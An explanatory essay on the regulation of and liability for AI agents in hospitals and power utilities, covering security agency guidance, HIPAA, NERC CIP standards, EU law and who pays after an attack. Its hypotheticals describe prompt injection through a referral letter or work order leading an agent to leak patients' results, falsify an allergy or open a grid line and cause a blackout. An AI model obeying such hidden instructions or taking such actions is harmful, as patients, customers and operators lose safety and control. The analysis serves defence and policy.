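Six security agencies from five countries advise organisations to keep AI agents away from sensitive and high-risk work for now, but hospitals and utilities are already connecting agents to their systems, usually with some restrictions. Under American law, the hospital or utility normally answers to its regulator for what its agent does, even if a malicious prompt in a stranger's letter misled the agent. It is much less clear who has to compensate the patients or customers.

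### What the agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote in May that organisations should never give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out any agent that opens patients' charts, even one chart at a time. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

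The agencies' main reason is that testing is still poor. A small change in wording can alter an evaluation's result, and the tests only partly reflect real working conditions. The agencies think this makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until testing improves, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

Other parts of the guidance are less strict. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and fresh credentials for privileged ones, which an agent limited to low-risk work would not need. It also describes widening an agent's access in stages as experience builds up. A hospital that confines its agent to the open chart follows the warning against broad access but still uses the agent for a sensitive task, which the guidance advises against.

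In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies gave more specific advice for physical equipment, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. The agencies were concerned that models can produce plausible but false information, so their objection applies even without an attack. Summarising maintenance requests isn't a safety decision, but energising a power line near a repair crew is.

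The guidance allows AI in control systems but recommends that operators limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and that they keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual work. It also recommends one-way data flows, in which the OT network sends out the data the AI needs and the AI has no standing connection back in. This would close the work-order agent's direct route to the voltage regulator.

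The voluntary guidance says, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but doesn't specify which humans. It leaves operators to agree on responsibilities with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any contractor that connects the two. It also says their contracts should require suppliers to explain a product's AI features and let the operator turn them off.

### The case for access

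An agent needs to open a patient's chart to summarise the results, or read the state of the grid to plan a repair. Supporters of access accept the danger but think narrow permissions and checks outside the model can contain it. Developers add that software may supervise an agent better than people do, as Anthropic's automatic checker did in the company's own test.

Few of the benefits are well measured. ECU Health's estimate of 20 hours saved a week comes from a single hospital system and doesn't include the effects of any mistakes. In Xia's solar simulation, a simple script with a good gate released more of the safe power than the Claude agents did, which supports automation but not the use of language models. CISA's guidance includes a worked example in which a fictional company uses AI to predict generator failures, with made-up targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.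 The example shows what a utility could measure before deciding whether the risk is worth taking.

Supporters can also point out that the manual processes are far from safe. Human mistakes led to the spreadsheet upload in Baltimore and left a grid-monitoring program switched off before the 2003 blackout. Health data breaches reported to the US health department (HHS) doubled between 2018 and 2023, and the number of people affected rose by 950%, according to Mondaq's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Shifts Warrant Study And Comment*. Almost all of this increase happened before hospitals had AI agents.

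It is fair to compare an agent's errors with those people make now, but simply counting errors would make the agent look safer than it is. A misled agent can repeat its mistake across many charts and hospitals, while a tired clerk who misreads a letter harms one patient.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether gates can be trusted. Supporters can cite the strong test results of CaMeL and of Lee and colleagues' fixed rule. Sceptics can reply that these gates depend on information someone has to get right beforehand, and that well-designed false data still got some unsafe requests past Xia's best grid gate.

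Both sides are right, but about different gates. To check whether an address belongs to a patient's practice, software needs only an accurate list. To check a voltage, it needs accurate data on the state of the grid, which an attacker may be able to falsify. The case for access is therefore stronger for an agent that replies to referral letters than for one that adjusts a feeder. Sceptics might change their minds about grid gates if one performed well for a year on a real utility's data, with testers allowed to adapt their attacks.

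An agent that only gives advice may still be unsafe in practice. One-way data flows depend on a person to stop bad advice before it reaches the equipment, and people approve many harmful requests. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they see and hear themselves. Even without that training, advice-only access limits the scale of an attack, because an engineer would have to type each false voltage into SCADA and won't type thousands.

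The two sides also differ over who should bear the costs. In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS to withdraw stricter security rules, mainly because of the expense and short deadlines. Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office that enforces health privacy law, answered in March that "there's a very high cost of doing nothing", according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. She also said her office hadn't decided which changes to adopt.

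Neither argument accounts for all the harm to patients. The hospital benefits from the time an agent saves and pays for its safeguards, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks may live with the consequences for decades. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to prevent it, which is the usual case for regulation.

### American health law

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data, control access to it and keep audit records. The rule also binds "business associates", the outside companies that handle this data for hospitals. It doesn't mention AI agents, but its duties apply to any software that uses the data. The risk assessment must be thorough, and a hospital that connected an agent to its EHR would struggle to defend an assessment that left out prompt injection.

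HIPAA's Security Rule has had no major update since 2013. HHS overhauled the Privacy Rule in November 2026, but National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains that this left the Security Rule unchanged. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that HHS decided against a new exception to the minimum necessary standard for some care-coordination disclosures.

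The stricter Security Rule that the hospitals opposed is still a proposal. HHS expects to take final action in July 2027, 14 months later than it had planned, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The proposal would require a technology inventory, yearly penetration tests, and yearly written confirmation that business associates have certain safeguards in place. An inventory could help a hospital find agents it didn't know about. The proposal would also require stronger authentication, but that would not stop a misled agent.

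HIPAA's separate breach notification rule requires a hospital to tell patients within 60 days of discovering that someone improperly obtained or saw their unprotected data, unless it can show a low probability that the data has been compromised. If an agent emailed four patients' results to an attacker, the hospital would almost certainly have to notify those patients.

It is less clear whether the notification rule applies when a hostile letter makes the agent record a false allergy, because nobody may have seen or taken data they shouldn't have. The Security Rule does, however, require hospitals to protect data from improper alteration. The notification rule also excuses some good-faith mistakes by staff and others acting under the hospital's authority, if the data goes no further, but its text doesn't settle whether this covers an agent that opened 40 charts on a stranger's instructions.

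### Grid-security standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and audits some of the companies that must follow them. One standard, CIP-004, requires companies to authorise access to their more important control systems and to withdraw it when it is no longer needed.

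In October 2026, FERC's staff reported that AI tools were increasingly common in networks subject to CIP and linked them to the access rules in CIP-004. Companies generally had the tools under control but managed the tools' access in different ways, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The report didn't create a new standard. CIP-004 can require a utility to decide whether an agent should have access, but a misled agent does its damage with access the utility has already approved.

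The agent may also change after it is approved. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier can replace the model behind a product without altering anything in the baseline, the configuration record that CIP-010 requires. A utility could test an agent against prompt injection in March and be running a weaker model by June without having requested a change. Ampyx Cyber suggests that a new model version or wider permissions should reopen the decision to approve the agent.

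Most smaller equipment falls outside the standards. The usual threshold for solar, wind and battery plants is a combined capacity of more than 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW), connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Xia's whole simulated feeder, at 8.13 MW, is far below that. The voltage regulator in the work-order case would probably also be on a local line, where state regulators rather than NERC set most of the rules.

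Many small plants under one controller can together affect the whole grid. The 2026 audits found parent companies and contractors controlling several operators' generation from one place. Together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, but each operator had rated its own systems as low impact. FERC's staff had already told companies to consider distributed energy resources when rating their control centres, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

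FERC (2026) has also approved a new standard, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems. The standard adds password protections for remote users and requires companies to detect intrusions, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. These measures would make it harder to carry out attacks like the one on Poland's wind and solar farms, but would do much less against a misled agent.

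### European law

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, whose makers will have to protect them against outsiders who try to change their behaviour. An amendment in July postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities come under a separate rule. Replacing the model inside an agent might count as a significant change, but no court has ruled on this yet.

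Some hospital and grid agents may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. For electricity, the category covers AI intended as a safety component, which might not include an agent that schedules maintenance or prepares settings. In hospitals, an agent that answers referral letters may not qualify as a medical device. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations that use high-risk systems must ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

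The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. They include reporting and managing systemic risks for the largest models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties apply to the model in general, so they don't determine whether a particular hospital's agent should be able to email records.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers many hospitals and electricity companies through national laws. It requires them to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Its definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of data, so a European hospital could have to report falsified charts even if an American hospital had no duty to do so. But NIS2 doesn't set specific limits on what an agent may do, and developing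 a language model doesn't by itself bring a company under the directive.

### Who answers for a hospital leak?

Suppose the referral letter works at an American hospital, and a vendor's agent, which uses a model on the developer's servers, emails four patients' results to the attacker. The hospital has to investigate and notify the patients, and it can't escape that duty by blaming the software. The vendor is a business associate, so it too must protect the data, and it must report the breach to the hospital.

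The model developer's obligations under HIPAA depend on where the model runs. A developer that receives patient data on its own servers to provide the service is normally a business associate too. If the hospital instead downloaded an open model and ran it on its own machines, the developer would never receive the data, and HIPAA wouldn't apply to the developer.

HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for a violation, so they have to rely on other laws, such as state negligence law. How those laws apply to an attack like this is mostly untested. A patient's lawyer could argue that everyone in the industry knew about hidden instructions and that a fixed list of recipients would have stopped this attack. The vendor might reply that the hospital chose the agent's permissions, and the developer might reply that it had warned customers no model was immune. Published attack success rates could help either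 side, because they warned the hospital of the risk but are also evidence that the developer foresaw it.

Investigators may also struggle to establish what went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents updating records, each handling a small part of the task. If the outcome is wrong, investigators may be unable to tell from scattered logs which agent or design decision caused it. The directorate and its partners advise organisations to assign legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies. A hospital and its vendor can agree by contract how to split the costs, but the contract can't remove patients' rights against either of them.

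European patients may find it easier to sue a manufacturer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury from a defective product, so it could help a patient harmed by a false allergy entry more than one who lost only their privacy.

### Who answers for a power cut?

In the grid version, a work order leads a utility's agent to open the direct line on the three-bus grid when demand is 150 MW, and the resulting overload causes a power cut.

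If the lines belong to the high-voltage grid, the utility answers to NERC and FERC. It can hire a contractor but remains responsible for meeting the standards. The vendor and the model developer usually have no direct duties under CIP, so their obligations come from their contracts. If the utility followed every CIP requirement on access and still caused the power cut, regulators would have to look to the separate standards on operating lines within their limits.

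FERC's enforcement office has directly addressed responsibility for AI, but only in energy trading. Its November 2026 guidance states that a company can't defend itself against a charge of market manipulation by saying it relied on AI, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). Manipulation requires intent, and FERC said that how people train and monitor the AI will be critical in judging intent. A company whose trading agent obeyed a hidden instruction would presumably argue that it lacked intent, and the guidance doesn't resolve that case.

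Customers may recover nothing, because in many American states a utility's terms of service protect it from claims over a power cut unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A customer could argue that it was grossly negligent to let a language model operate breakers after nine agencies had advised against using one for safety decisions. The utility would answer that the advice was voluntary and that it had installed a gate. No court has yet decided between these arguments.
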